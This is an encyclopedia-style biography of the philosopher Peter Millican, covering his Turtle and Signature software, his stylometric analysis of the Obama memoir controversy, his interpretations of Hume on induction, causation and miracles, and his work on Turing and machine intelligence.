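# Peter Millican: a career in philosophy and computing

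## Education and twenty years at Leeds

Peter Millican (born 1958) is a British philosopher, Gilbert Ryle Fellow and Professor of Philosophy at Hertford College, Oxford. He is known for his work on David Hume and for his long effort, as a teacher and programmer, to join philosophy to computing. Hume (1711–1776) was the Scottish philosopher and historian who asked how far reason can support people's beliefs about the world. Millican also keeps returning to Alan Turing (1912–1954), the English mathematician who worked out in 1936 what a computing machine can do in principle and proposed a test for machine intelligence in 1950.

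Millican went to Lincoln College, Oxford, in 1976 to read mathematics, but graduated in philosophy and theology in 1980. He stayed on for the BPhil, Oxford's graduate degree in philosophy, and completed it in 1982 with a thesis in philosophical logic. From 1983 he taught at Glasgow. According to Hertford College's *Professor Peter Millican*, he lectured there in the philosophy of religion. Millican writes on his website that programming came to play a large part in his life "almost by accident".

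In 1985 Leeds gave him a permanent lectureship in both subjects, which he held for twenty years. While working there he took two more research degrees: a PhD on Hume, induction (reasoning from what people have observed to what they have not) and probability, and an MSc in computer science. The website of The Turtle System, his teaching software, lists a 2004 thesis, *Turtle: Innovative Software for the Learning of Computing Concepts*, which is probably the one for his MSc.

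While at Leeds, Millican also edited *Philosophical Ethics in Reproductive Medicine* (1992) with D. Bromham, M. Dalton and J. Jackson, a collection on the ethics of fertility treatment and related medicine. His chapter, "The Complex Problem of Abortion", is among his better-known papers outside Hume scholarship. In 1996 he and Andy Clark co-edited two volumes on Turing's legacy. He also played chess by post and became an International Correspondence Chess Grandmaster in the later 1990s.

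The joint post was mostly a teaching job. Millican spent much of it introducing computer science and programming to humanities students, often in large groups taking the course as an elective. He thinks such students should learn to program partly because programming is enjoyable, creative work, and partly because a program can test an idea. For example, someone who wonders whether co-operation could survive among selfish agents can write a short program in which such agents meet and multiply, and watch what happens. In *Philosophy and Society*, a TEDx talk from his Oxford years, Millican went further, arguing that many influential theories rest on simplistic pictures of human behaviour because unaided analysis could not handle anything more complex, and that even short, readable programs can overturn them.

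None of that helps a student who cannot get a program to run.

### Turtle

Millican recalled in SwitchedOn, a magazine for computing teachers, that syntax errors were the biggest obstacle when he taught novices at Leeds in the 1990s. A missing bracket can stop a program from running. Helpers rushed from student to student looking for mistakes, most of them trivial, and students got through practical sessions more by stubbornness than by delight in having made something.

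His remedy was Turtle, whose first version dates from early 2000. Its basic idea, an imaginary turtle that moves around the screen and draws a line as it goes, came from Seymour Papert, the mathematician behind the teaching language Logo. In a follow-up article, Millican takes teachers through a first program. The canvas is 1,000 units square, and the turtle starts in the middle, facing north. The command `forward(450)` draws a line straight up, stopping 50 units short of the edge. `right(90)` turns the turtle east without drawing, and `forward(300)` then draws a line to the right. Between the moves, `pause(1000)` pauses the program for a second so that a beginner can match each line to the instruction that drew it. Boxes at the top of the screen show the turtle's position and direction as they change.

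This is very simple, but it already involves a good deal of programming. The computer carries out instructions in order, each starting from the state the last one left. Loops come next. If a loop runs `forward(200)` and `right(90)` four times, the turtle draws a square; if it runs five times with a turn of 72 degrees, the turtle draws a pentagon. If the angle is wrong, anyone can see that the shape doesn't close, whereas the same mistake in a program that prints a column of figures is much easier to miss. The built-in examples progress to considerably more advanced programs. In a later version they include a 49-line Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules, and a 116-line noughts-and-crosses player that never loses.

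Pictures don't help with missing brackets, though, and the first Turtle didn't handle those well either. It read and executed a program one line at a time, which made it hard to give a useful error message when the mistake was in a loop inside another loop. So Millican wrote a compiler, which analyses the whole program first and translates it into simple numerical codes that a simulated "Turtle Machine" then runs. He also kept the language small. With few constructions available, a garbled line has few possible intended meanings, so the software can point to the fault and suggest a repair. The version he described in *SwitchedOn* had about 150 different syntax messages.

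He reports that students at Leeds could then fix the vast majority of their syntax errors without further help. This is his own account of his classes, with no comparison group, so it shows that the approach worked for him but not how much better it is than others. He set out the teaching results at length in his 2004 thesis, which The Turtle System's *Peter Millican’s Research Thesis* offers with an appendix of student work.

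The compiler also let students view the numerical code and watch it run step by step, which taught them something about how a computer works. Because the software could count the commands in a program, Millican could set tasks such as writing at least 50 lines with at least two kinds of loop, and check the results very quickly. In large elective classes, this freed hours of marking time for teaching. After he left Leeds, he developed Turtle into a free system for schools, partly funded by the Department for Education. It has supported Python since 2022.

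### Signature

Turtle was for people learning to program, while Signature was for people in the humanities who wanted to put a computer to use straight away. Signature is a tool for stylometry, the statistical comparison of texts by measurable features of style, often to test who wrote them. Guillén-Nieto, Vargas-Sierra and colleagues (2008), in *Exploring State-of-the-Art Software for Forensic Authorship Identification*, reviewed version 1.0, which Millican had released in May 2003 as free software for education.

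Users load texts into Signature as plain text or web-page files, and can merge several into one or cut a text in half. The program then measures the lengths of words, sentences and paragraphs, counts how often each letter and punctuation mark occurs, and graphs the results. Users can also list words whose frequencies they want to compare. The analysis doesn't involve meaning; the hope is that writers have habits they are barely aware of, and that these show up in the counts.

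Signature uses a chi-square test to test whether two sets of counts differ significantly. For example, it could compare how many words of each length appear in two 1,000-word texts.

| Word length | Text A | Text B | Expected in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 letters | 450 | 400 | 425 |
| 4–6 letters | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| 7 or more letters | 200 | 250 | 225 |

The last column gives the counts expected if both texts followed the same pattern. For each of the six observed counts, one subtracts the expected count, squares the difference and divides by the expected count. The short words contribute 25²/425, or about 1.47, twice; the long words contribute 25²/225, or about 2.78, twice; the middle row contributes nothing. The sum is about 8.5. A table with three rows and two texts has two degrees of freedom, meaning two counts that can vary freely once the totals are fixed. For that case, the University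 of Alberta's *Statistical analysis*, a guide for work on literary texts, gives thresholds of 5.99 and 9.21. The sum is above the first and below the second, so if the two texts did share a pattern, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in twenty but more than one time in a hundred.

The longer the texts, the smaller the difference that counts as significant. In the example, the share of short words differs by five percentage points. If each text were 100,000 words long, the length of a book, a difference of half a point would give exactly the same score. Almost any two books, even two by the same person, will differ by that much on some measure. The test also treats each word as an independent draw, although words in a sentence depend on one another. Guillén-Nieto and colleagues warn that language may vary more than the phenomena for which scientists commonly use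 such tests, and advise caution with the results. A "significant" difference between two books is therefore very weak evidence that they had different authors.

Similarity can also mislead. Two people who write the same kind of prose for the same readers may well use sentences of about the same length, so a match in sentence length alone would not show that they are the same person. It can be stronger evidence if the disputed text is closer to the candidate's writing than to that of others who were writing the same kind of thing at the same time.

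Scholars adopted Signature for their own work. In 2007 Frederick Burwick and James McKusick published an anonymous English translation of Goethe's *Faust* under Samuel Taylor Coleridge's name, with a final chapter of stylometry done in Signature. According to the University of Oxford's *The Philosophy of Computer Programming and its Applications*, a case study of the public effects of Millican's work, the attribution started a literary controversy that was still going on years later.

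### The Obama memoir

The program's most public use came during the American presidential campaign of 2008, in a dispute that Millican did not start. Jack Cashill, a writer for conservative websites, was arguing that Barack Obama had not written his memoir *Dreams from My Father* (1995). Cashill claimed that Bill Ayers had written the book, or at least contributed heavily to it. Ayers was a Chicago professor who had co-founded the Weather Underground, a radical group that bombed public buildings around 1970. He had published his own memoir, *Fugitive Days*, in 2001.

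Much of Cashill's evidence was a list of resemblances. Washington Monthly's gleeful *In Which I Discover Bill Ayers In My Head* quotes his catalogue of sea words that appear in both men's work, among them fog, ships, tides and "murky". The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money cited another resemblance, that an extract from each book scored almost the same on a reading-ease scale (54 and 54.8). Such scales depend on little more than the length of sentences and words, so many unrelated books will match as closely. Cashill also looked for firmer evidence. Cashill, in *Who Wrote [Obama's Book] Dreams and Why It Matters*, says he consulted Patrick Juola, a specialist in computer analysis of authorship, who told him not to rely on it for so sensitive a question because "the accuracy just isn't there".

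Others went ahead, and Cashill cited analyses that American researchers had made with Signature. One result in circulation came from Ed Gold, a systems engineer, who reports in *Yavelow Study Confirms Ayers Hand* that *Dreams* is significantly closer in style to *Fugitive Days* than to Obama's other books, such as *The Audacity of Hope*. Gold adds that the match is stronger for the passages that Cashill believed Ayers had written, taken alone.

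By October 2008, Millican had been at Oxford for three years. On the 26th, nine days before the election, he received what he described as an "urgent call" from Robert Fox, a California businessman (The Register, *Oxford don offered $10,000 for proof terrorist penned Obama memoir*, 2008). Fox's brother-in-law, Chris Cannon, was a Republican congressman from Utah. Fox offered $10,000 for a comparison of the two memoirs and sent the texts. Millican took a preliminary look, found the charge "very implausible", and agreed terms for a proper study. He then said that the results would have to be made public whatever they were.

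The proposal ended there, though accounts differ on how. *The Sunday Times* broke the story on 2 November, and UPI's *Obama book under scrutiny* (2008), published the same day, confirms the date. Media Matters' *Hannity, Andersen advance discredited claim that Ayers helped Obama pen his autobiography* (2009) reprints much of the newspaper's report, which says the backers' interest "waned" once Millican named his condition. The University of Oxford's later case study says that Cannon approached Millican, who refused because he had no assurance about publication. The newspaper's account of who made contact is more reliable, since its reporters spoke to everyone involved and Fox did not deny making contact, although Fox and Cannon each said the other had taken the initiative. Both accounts agree that Millican would not do the work without a promise to publish, which he did not receive.

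He did the analysis anyway, without payment from Fox, and put his conclusions on his website. He was "totally confident" that the allegation was false. Cherwell's *Oxford don embroiled in Obama smear* reported that, apart from the statistics, he thought it unlikely that Ayers would have written another man's memoir before his own.

He was right to rely on both kinds of reason, because the counts alone could not have justified that much confidence either way. Genre could explain Gold's main finding, since *Dreams* and *Fugitive Days* are both memoirs, while *The Audacity of Hope* is a politician's book about policy, and genre affects the features that a program like Signature counts. Partyka (2015), in *Testing Authorship Attribution with Signature*, ran Philip Roth's novels through the program and found that *The Facts*, Roth's autobiography, differed markedly from his fiction in sentence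 and paragraph length, though nobody doubts that he wrote it. Gold's second finding is weaker evidence still, because Cashill had picked those passages for sounding to him like Ayers, so their resemblance to Ayers is no surprise.

Millican's comparison of style can remove the supposed evidence for a ghostwriter, but it cannot show that Obama wrote every page or that no friend touched a draft. The ghostwriting claim persisted, and in September 2009 the author Christopher Andersen repeated it on Sean Hannity's television programme. In his new book, he called Ayers's contribution significant.

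In July 2013, *The Sunday Times* suspected that J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a first crime novel published under the name Robert Galbraith. This time Millican compared the book with other crime novels as well as with Rowling's known work. He found it significantly closer to her work, including the Harry Potter books, than to the other novels. Rowling then admitted that she had written it.

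## Hume on induction, causation and miracles

Millican's reputation as a Hume scholar rests above all on his reading of Hume's argument about induction, the subject of his Leeds doctorate. Hume gave the argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), his first and longest philosophical work; in the *Abstract* (1740), a pamphlet advertising the *Treatise*; and in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), which treats many of the *Treatise*'s questions more briefly. Millican wrote long papers on the argument in 1995, 2002 and 2012, and changed his mind on an important point during that time.

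### Induction

In the *Abstract*, Hume imagines Adam, newly created and without experience, watching one billiard ball roll towards another. Adam cannot tell that the second ball will move. He can just as easily imagine something else happening, and nothing in the look of the balls favours one outcome. After he has seen several collisions, he expects the next one to go the same way. Hume asks what leads Adam from the past collisions to this expectation.

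Millican (2012), in *Hume’s ‘Scepticism’ about Induction*, lays out the *Enquiry* version as a diagram of 20 linked propositions. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Any inference to something unobserved relies on cause and effect, and people learn what causes what only from experience.
2. Using experience in this way takes for granted the uniformity principle, the assumption that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones.
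3. Demonstration, the kind of proof found in mathematics, cannot establish that principle. It would have to show that a change in the course of nature is impossible, but anyone can conceive of such a change without contradiction.
4. Probable reasoning, which for Hume covers every inference from experience, cannot establish it either, because all such reasoning already assumes it.
5. So the principle has no foundation in reason, and neither does any inference that depends on it.

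Step 4 is the one people most often try to get around. "Induction has always worked" is a statement about the past, and only someone who already trusts induction will take it as a reason to expect anything in the future. In the *Enquiry*, Hume also rules out two possible justifications that the earlier versions skip. He argues that the senses don't reveal the powers by which objects act, and that the principle isn't self-evident. Hume attributes inductive inference to custom, or habit. Repeated experience leads the mind to pass from one thing to what usually accompanies it.

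Scholars have disagreed about what Hume meant by "no foundation in reason". Older critics took him to be saying that all inductive conclusions are equally worthless, or in Barry Stroud's words, that "all possible beliefs about the unobserved are tied for last place". Antony Flew and David Stove thought he reached this conclusion by assuming that only a logical guarantee can justify an inference. This reading is very hard to reconcile with Hume's other work, since he wrote history and economics and said that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". Flew had to accuse him of flagrant inconsistency. From 1975 many scholars held instead that Hume adopted a narrow, purely deductive notion of reason only to discredit it. Millican in 1995 and Don Garrett in 1997 independently argued that the text doesn't support this either. John Locke had already accepted that probable reasoning falls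 short of certainty, so Hume would hardly have been saying anything new by showing that induction isn't deductive.

They disagreed about what should replace it. Garrett takes "reason" to be Hume's name for the faculty of making inferences, and reads the conclusion as psychology: no argument causes people to reason inductively, because no argument would persuade anyone who didn't already do so. David Owen also reads it as psychology, but thinks Hume was rejecting Locke's picture of reasoning as a chain of intermediate ideas, since someone who sees a flame simply expects heat. Owen points out that Hume follows his "sceptical doubts" with a "sceptical solution" that explains how habit produces belief, which would be an odd solution to a doubt about whether the belief is justified.

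Millican replies that bad arguments persuade people too. If Hume was asking what causes the belief in uniformity, he needed to rule out fallacies as well as good arguments, and he ruled out only good ones. One possible example came from Hume's friend Richard Price, who argued that every change must have a cause, so a constant pattern must come from causes that operate constantly. Hume denied that the first premise is self-evident, but people often believe things because of a false premise. Hume published seven editions of the *Enquiry* after Price's argument appeared, and if his own argument was psychological, none of them closed this gap.

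A second objection concerns inferences that people draw deliberately. Hume allows that someone can conclude a good deal from a single experiment by consciously applying a general principle of uniformity. This chain of reasoning seems to be a counterexample to the conclusion that Owen and Garrett attribute to him. Garrett answers that every such inference still contains a step that no argument supports, the original move from observed to unobserved. Millican objects that this step belongs to an earlier inference, the one that established the principle. Counting it as part of the later inference makes sense in an account of justification, because a poorly supported principle weakens any inference that relies on it, but it makes much less sense in a description of what happens in someone's mind.

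Garrett, in turn, objected that Hume gives almost no sign of using "reason" in a special sense that he means to reject. This counted against Millican's earlier reading, on which Hume was attacking Locke's idea that reason perceives probable connections. By 2012 Millican called the objection "by far the strongest weapon in Garrett's armoury" and revised his view. He now takes Hume's "reason" to mean the mind's whole capacity for finding out what is true, as Hume's contemporaries such as Francis Hutcheson used the word. The four sources of support that Hume excludes in the *Enquiry* (the senses, self-evidence, demonstration and probable reasoning) match the kinds of evidence he listed in a letter of 1745. On this reading, induction is still an operation of reason, but it is driven by habit rather than by any perception of evidence.

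So Hume's sceptical argument does not lead him to reject induction. Someone who refuses to trust any faculty until it has been proved reliable will never trust one, because the proof would have to use those same faculties. Hume therefore trusts them unless he has a reason not to. His argument gives no reason to stop trusting induction, and nobody has an alternative to it. He does take the argument as a reason for modesty, since people who can't say why they expect a stone to fall should be wary of theories about the origin of worlds.

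Millican's reading is much more convincing for the *Enquiry* than for the *Treatise*. In the *Treatise*, Hume treats the circularity in step 4 as causal, saying that one principle can't both produce another and be produced by it. Someone describing the workings of the mind would put it just this way, though Millican thinks Hume chose the wording to set up a joke. In the *Enquiry*, the fault is plainly logical, because the argument takes for granted "the very point in question".

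Others have since argued for versions of both halves of his view. Qu argues in *Hume's Positive Argument on Induction* that the *Enquiry* contains a real justification of inductive practice, while Dimech argues in *Quasi-Realism and Inductive Scepticism in Hume's Theory of Causation* that Hume was an inductive sceptic.

### Causation and the New Hume

Hume also held that custom is the source of the idea of causal necessity. He thought ideas are copies of earlier sensations or feelings, so he looked for the one from which the idea of "necessary connection" was copied. In a single collision between two balls, he found only that one ball touches the other and that its movement comes first. Repetition changes nothing in the balls, but it leads the observer's mind to pass from the first event to the second. Hume accordingly gave two definitions of a cause. The first is an object followed by another,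 where similar objects are always followed in the same way. The second is an object whose appearance leads the mind to the idea of the object that follows it.

The traditional view is that Hume thought causation in objects is nothing more than regularity, because talk of anything further has no meaning. The New Hume is the reading on which he believed in real causal powers beyond the regularities people observe. John Wright put it forward in *The Sceptical Realism of David Hume* (1983), and Edward Craig and Galen Strawson gave it influential support. Kenneth Winkler, a critic, gave it the nickname in 1991. Its defenders note that Hume writes freely of "secret powers" in nature, and they argue that a sceptic who can't detect such powers has no grounds for denying them. Peter Kail holds a weaker version, in which Hume was agnostic about them. Millican (2011), in *Hume, Causal Realism, and Free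 Will*, counts this as New Hume too, since being agnostic about powers requires being able to make sense of them.

His fullest attack on the New Humeans was *Hume, Causal Realism, and Causal Science*, a 66-page paper published in *Mind* in 2009. Millican argued that they had drawn the wrong conclusion from Hume's enthusiasm for causal science. Hume's point was that if causation involves nothing hidden that only pure reason could grasp, then science needs only careful observation of which events follow which. Hume's "powers" can be ordinary ones, the underlying structures that let people discover laws and make predictions.

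Millican puts most weight on an objection from Hume's treatment of free will. Everyone agrees that matter acts by necessity. Hume says that this necessity consists of the constant conjunction of similar events and the inference people draw from one to the other. He then shows that human actions have both. People with the same motives tend to act alike, and everyone relies on this when dealing with others. So human actions are necessary in the same sense as the motions of matter.

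If an opponent replies that matter has some further, stronger necessity that actions lack, Hume answers that nobody has any idea of such a necessity. He could not give this answer if he believed in one, or even thought it a meaningful possibility. He used the same analysis against philosophers who argued that matter could never produce thought. Since anything may turn out to cause anything, a constant conjunction between motion and thought is enough to make one the cause of the other.

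The New Humeans and their allies had answers. Some commentators, including Helen Beebee, deny that the two definitions state what "cause" means. The definitions may instead describe the circumstances in which people judge that one thing causes another. If so, applying them to human action leaves open what else causation involves. Another answer is that "no idea" means only no adequate idea. On Wright's account, people cannot conceive of the real forces in nature, but natural instinct makes them believe in such forces.

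That second answer faces a problem in the same section of the *Enquiry*. Hume asks why people who treat human actions as predictable still deny that those actions are necessary, and he blames the belief that Wright describes. People imagine that they perceive something like a necessary connection in matter, feel none in their own minds, and conclude that the two must differ. Hume treats this as a mistake to correct. Beebee's answer is harder to dismiss, but it has to explain why Hume says twice that the two circumstances make up the "whole" of the necessity in matter. By then, Millican thought it was "time to call it a day".

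The debate continued, partly because the traditional reading has its own difficulty. Hume's first definition is about events in the world, whereas the second depends on what happens in an observer's mind, and it is unclear how necessity can be both. *Hume’s Theory of Causation* (2011), an article in the journal *Teorie vědy*, distinguished an early theory from a mature one and found the New Hume in the mature one. Meanwhile, many scholars adopted a third position, projectivism, which holds that people who call events necessarily connected are projecting their own expectations onto the world. Millican (2024) attributes much of the confusion to the assumption that Hume thought causal necessity was subjective. He replies that wherever Hume applies his analysis, the first definition takes priority over the second. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, projectivism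 had recently looked likely to win the debate.

### Miracles

Millican both interprets and criticises Hume on miracles. Hume's maxim in Section 10 of the *Enquiry* is that no testimony can establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be even more miraculous than the event it reports. Hume seems to imagine weighing the reliability of the witness against the unlikelihood of the event.

This works very well in simple cases. Suppose that an event happens on one occasion in 10,000, and that a witness who has to say whether it happened is right 99% of the time. Over a million occasions, the results should look like this:

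| | Witness says it happened | Witness says it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| It happened (100 occasions) | 99 | 1 |
| It didn't happen (999,900 occasions) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the witness's 10,098 reports of the event are true. So when the witness reports the event, the chance that it happened is only about 1%, even though the witness is hardly ever wrong. Most people would guess a much higher figure, because they forget how rare the event is. Psychologists now call this the base rate fallacy, and Millican credits Hume with spotting it.

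Millican (2017), in *Hume’s Maxim against Miracles*, shows in general form that a true report is more likely than a false one exactly when the event is more probable than an error by the witness, which is Hume's maxim. If the event has probability *m* and the witness errs with probability *f*, a true report has probability *m*(1 − *f*) and a false one *f*(1 − *m*). These expand to *m* − *mf* and *f* − *mf*, so the first is greater exactly when *m* is greater than *f*.

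However, the formula assumes that there is only one way to be wrong. In *Weighing Up Hume’s “Of Miracles”*, Millican (2024) tests the maxim on a lottery of 1,000 tickets, reported by a newspaper that prints the right number 99% of the time and otherwise prints another number at random. If the lottery had 10,000 tickets, the two probabilities would be the same as before: one in 10,000 that a given ticket wins, and one in 100 that the paper is wrong. A ticket-holder who sees her number in the paper should be 99% confident that she has won, although the maxim implies that she shouldn't believe it. If the paper had made a mistake, it could have printed any of 9,999 losing numbers, so it was very unlikely to print hers.

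So the same reliability and the same rarity can justify 1% confidence in one case and 99% in another. Testimony therefore has no fixed strength independent of what it says. The 99% reliability figure measures how often the source is right, but how far to believe a particular report also depends on how likely the source was to produce that report by mistake. In another of Millican's examples, a newspaper prints the results of a draw with four possible outcomes, some far rarer than others, and is right 97% of the time. A report of the most common outcome is 99.99% likely to be true, and a report of the rarest is less than 0.01% likely. Price, who attacked Hume's essay, also made the mistake of treating the strength of testimony as fixed, arguing that a witness's reliability carries over unchanged to whatever the witness reports.

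Millican's repaired maxim compares the probability of the event with the probability that someone would report it, in that way, if it hadn't happened. This is correct but much less useful to a sceptic, because applying it takes detailed knowledge of how false reports arise. For a resurrection, one would have to ask how readily people invent, believe and pass on such stories. Hume takes up these questions in the second half of his essay, which Millican thinks is the stronger half.

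Even with perfect figures, counting the people who have stayed dead wouldn't bear on the Christian claim. Christians agree that the dead stay dead in the normal course of nature, but hold that God suspended this rule once, for a purpose. If the stars rearranged themselves to spell out religious messages, it could be quite rational to infer an invisible intelligence, however unusual the event. For Millican, the best argument against miracles is that people have reported huge numbers of them and not one has clearly survived critical scrutiny where scrutiny was possible.

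John Earman had been far harsher in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), calling the argument "a confection of rhetoric and schein Geld", or false money. Millican's *Earman on Hume on Miracles* (2013) replied to what he considered an abusive attack. Garrett defends Hume by arguing that a Humean proof, which rests on experience without exceptions, cancels any merely probable evidence against it. Millican answers that a believer can reject this principle because it assumes that the evidence for a law of nature outweighs all other evidence.

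### The two *Enquiry* volumes

Most of these arguments depend on treating the *Enquiry* as Hume's settled view, and Millican defended that reading in *Reading Hume on Human Understanding* (2002), a collection he edited. It follows the *Enquiry* topic by topic and includes essays by several of his opponents, with Strawson and Craig on causation and Garrett and Owen on miracles. Millican contributed the long paper on induction and another on the *Enquiry*'s context, aims and structure.

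The argument on induction is good evidence for his view. In the *Treatise* its core takes up six fairly short paragraphs, in the middle of a digression. A year later it fills 8 of the *Abstract*'s 35 paragraphs, and in the *Enquiry* it occupies almost a whole section, with much of the rest built around it. The *Enquiry* also drops some doctrines that had caused trouble, and gives a clear answer to the extreme sceptic, which the *Treatise* lacks. Late in life Hume asked readers to treat only the later works as his philosophy.

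Hume made that request while annoyed with critics who had attacked the *Treatise*, so it is not conclusive. The *Treatise* also remains the main source on subjects that the *Enquiry* largely leaves out, such as personal identity. Preferring the *Enquiry* doesn't always help Millican, because New Humeans prefer it too, for its fuller discussion of secret powers. He therefore built his free-will objection mainly on the *Enquiry*'s text.

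In 2007 he edited the *Enquiry* for the inexpensive paperback series Oxford World's Classics, with an introduction of nearly 50 pages. He is also editing a collection, *Recasting Hume's Treatise: The Development of Hume's Philosophy*, with Tamás Demeter for Oxford University Press. PhilPeople still listed it as forthcoming in June 2026.

Millican co-edited *Hume Studies*, the specialist journal in the field, from 2005 to 2010. In 2010–11 he was the first holder of a visiting fellowship named after Hume at the University of Edinburgh. The fellowship coincided with the 300th anniversary of Hume's birth, and in June 2011 he and Garrett appeared together in Edinburgh to discuss reason, induction and causation.

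He also runs davidhume.org with Amyas Merivale, his former doctoral student. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume on Miracles*, says the site offers all of Hume's texts, free and searchable, and that its text of the *Enquiry* is the same as in his 2007 edition. The two plan to extend the work to about 70 other early modern authors, a quarter of them women, under the name English Philosophical Texts Online.

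## Turing, ELIZA and machine intelligence

Hume thought nobody could rule out in advance that matter might produce thought. Two centuries later, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing asked whether a digital computer could think. He proposed judging a machine by whether an interrogator can tell its typed answers from a person's, which people now call the Turing test. Millican has worked on Turing's question alongside his Hume scholarship since the 1990s.

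### The Legacy of Alan Turing

In 1990 the University of Sussex hosted a colloquium for the paper's fortieth anniversary. Millican and the philosopher Andy Clark edited the proceedings, a collection of 27 papers published in 1996 as *The Legacy of Alan Turing*. The first volume, *Machines and Thought*, covers the three ideas that PhilPeople lists as associated with Turing's name: the test, the Turing machine (an imaginary computer he described in 1936) and the Church–Turing thesis, roughly that such a machine can do any calculation a person could do by following rules. The second, *Connectionism, Concepts, and Folk Psychology*, is mostly about the mind and attempts to explain thinking with networks of simple units resembling neurons. The contributors included Robin Gandy and Donald Michie, who had both been close to Turing, and Herbert Simon, Paul Churchland and Douglas Hofstadter.

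Robert French's chapter criticises the Turing test, arguing that an interrogator can always expose a computer with questions that draw on a lifetime of human associations. For example, the interrogator could ask for a rating from 0 to 10 of "Flugbloggs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, or of "Flugly" as a surname for a glamorous film star. People find these questions easy, though nobody taught them the answers. A computer with a different history would be exposed by its answers however clever it was, so French thinks the test detects membership of a human culture and is nearly useless for detecting intelligence.

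In their review of both volumes of *The Legacy of Alan Turing*, Copeland and Proudfoot agree that the test favours humans but reject most of French's argument. A computer could pose as a foreigner, for instance, since Turing allowed it all sorts of tricks. French's argument also depends on the claim that only a machine physically just like a person could pick up the right associations, and they found no support for this in his chapter. Language models have since made that claim much harder to defend, because they learn a great many human associations from text alone.

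J. R. Lucas uses a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue that minds are not machines. Gödel showed that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. If someone claims that Lucas's mind is a particular machine, Lucas can construct the statement that this machine can't prove, see that it is true, and conclude that his mind isn't that machine. He can repeat the argument for any other machine.

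Turing had already answered Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem. The theorem applies to machines that never make mistakes, and mathematicians make them. Outdoing one machine also doesn't mean outdoing all of them at once. Gandy's chapter defends Turing's answer. Copeland and Proudfoot also argue that Lucas's argument, even if sound, would only show that the mind isn't a *Turing* machine. In his doctoral thesis, Turing had described "O-machines", which can perform a step that no Turing machine can, and a mind that worked like one would still be mechanical. The point about mistakes is the stronger objection, though, since nobody knows how to build an O-machine.

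Another dispute in the first volume concerns what counts as computing. Paul Caro, in Times Higher Education's *Guided Turing* (1997), illustrates Aaron Sloman's worry with leaves blowing about a forest floor. Under suitable rules, even their final pattern is the output of a computation. If everything computes, it is true but uninteresting that the brain does. Chris Fields proposes that a computation requires someone to measure and interpret the result. Copeland and Proudfoot think sensible limits on which interpretations to allow can solve the problem.

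The reviews were mixed. Copeland and Proudfoot called the quality very uneven, although they thought the first volume well focused. They also complained that few contributors besides Gandy and Michie had studied Turing closely, and that the editors had provided no bibliography of Turing's relevant work. Nine of the second volume's thirteen papers never mention him. This was a missed opportunity, because in 1948 Turing had described training a randomly connected network of neuron-like units. Caro thought "intelligence" might no longer be a useful concept, and wanted a theory of consciousness.

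### How human is Turing's idea of intelligence?

Millican later did some of the Turing scholarship that the reviewers had found missing. The Institute for Ethics in AI's page *Peter Millican* lists two papers, "The Philosophical Significance of the Turing Machine and the Turing Test" (2013) and "Alan Turing and Human-Like Intelligence", a chapter in *Human-like machine intelligence* (2021). In the second, he argues that Turing's account of intelligence is much less centred on human beings than it appears.

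Millican thinks Turing arrived at the Turing machine through the foundations of mathematics, and only later justified it by comparing it to a clerk doing calculations. In the 1930s, thousands of people worked as "computers", calculating by following instructions. The usual account is that Turing started by imagining one of these clerks at work and reduced the job to reading and writing symbols one at a time.

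The central argument of Turing's 1936 paper makes this plausible, because people hardly come into it:

1. Call a number computable if a machine can print its digits one after another without end, as with π.
2. A machine's instructions are a finite text, so all the machines can go in a numbered list, and so can the computable numbers.
3. Make a new number by taking the first digit of the first number, the second digit of the second, and so on, changing each one. The result differs from every number on the list.
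4. But a machine could apparently print this new number too, by working down the list, running each machine until it reaches the digit it needs, and changing that digit.
5. In that case the new number is computable and belongs on the list, which is a contradiction.

The mistake is in step 4. Some machines get stuck and stop producing digits, and the procedure must identify and exclude them in advance. The rest of the step is straightforward, so this must be the part that no machine can do. Turing went on to show that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula of logic, whether it is provable. The mathematician David Hilbert had hoped for such a procedure.

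The best evidence against Millican comes near the start of the same paper, where Turing compares his machine to a man computing a number. Copeland and Proudfoot likewise insist that the Church–Turing thesis, properly stated, is about what human clerks can do. But Turing may not have explained his ideas in the order they occurred to him, so neither point settles where the idea of the machine came from.

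Millican's next step relies on another result from 1936, the universal machine, which can read the instructions of any other Turing machine and carry them out. If one machine can run any program, and a program can capture human thinking, then human thinking is one variety of intelligence among many. Turing himself wrote that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. But universality concerns only what a machine can compute and doesn't settle which computations are intelligent. The one test Turing offered for that is resemblance to people. Millican's reading therefore works best if passing the test is evidence of intelligence and failing it is very weak evidence against it.

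Millican thinks Turing went seriously wrong about consciousness. Critics had told Turing that no machine could think unless it also felt. He replied that nobody can directly observe other people's feelings either, and that people politely assume others think. Millican objects that this reply treats machine intelligence as though it had to follow the human model. If intelligence doesn't require feeling, Turing could simply have said so. John Searle would not have accepted that answer, since he thought real understanding depends on consciousness.

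### Searle, Blockhead and the test

In 1980 Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, though he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He is doing everything a computer would do, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. The most common reply is that he is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and become the whole system himself, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

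Ned Block described Blockhead in 1981. It stores every sensible conversation of a given length in a table and looks up each reply. It could pass a Turing test of that length with no more intelligence than a dictionary. Nobody could build it, because the table would be too large. Even if a user had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, a ten-turn conversation would need 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, final entries. But Block's objection to defining intelligence by behaviour only requires the machine to be possible in principle.

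Millican gave eight lectures on Turing at Oxford in 2018, whose titles are listed in University of Oxford's *Peter Millican*. The first five go from Cantor's infinities to the halting problem, the sixth is on Turing's 1950 paper, the seventh covers Blockhead, the Chinese Room and ELIZA, and the eighth is called "Searle versus Turing". In University of Oxford's transcript (2018) of the last lecture, Millican admits that the seventh may have seemed to favour Searle, and promises to go "somewhat in the other direction". He says the 1950 paper's predictions for the year 2000 look "pretty plausible", but Turing's test looks "very dubious" as a criterion of intelligence.

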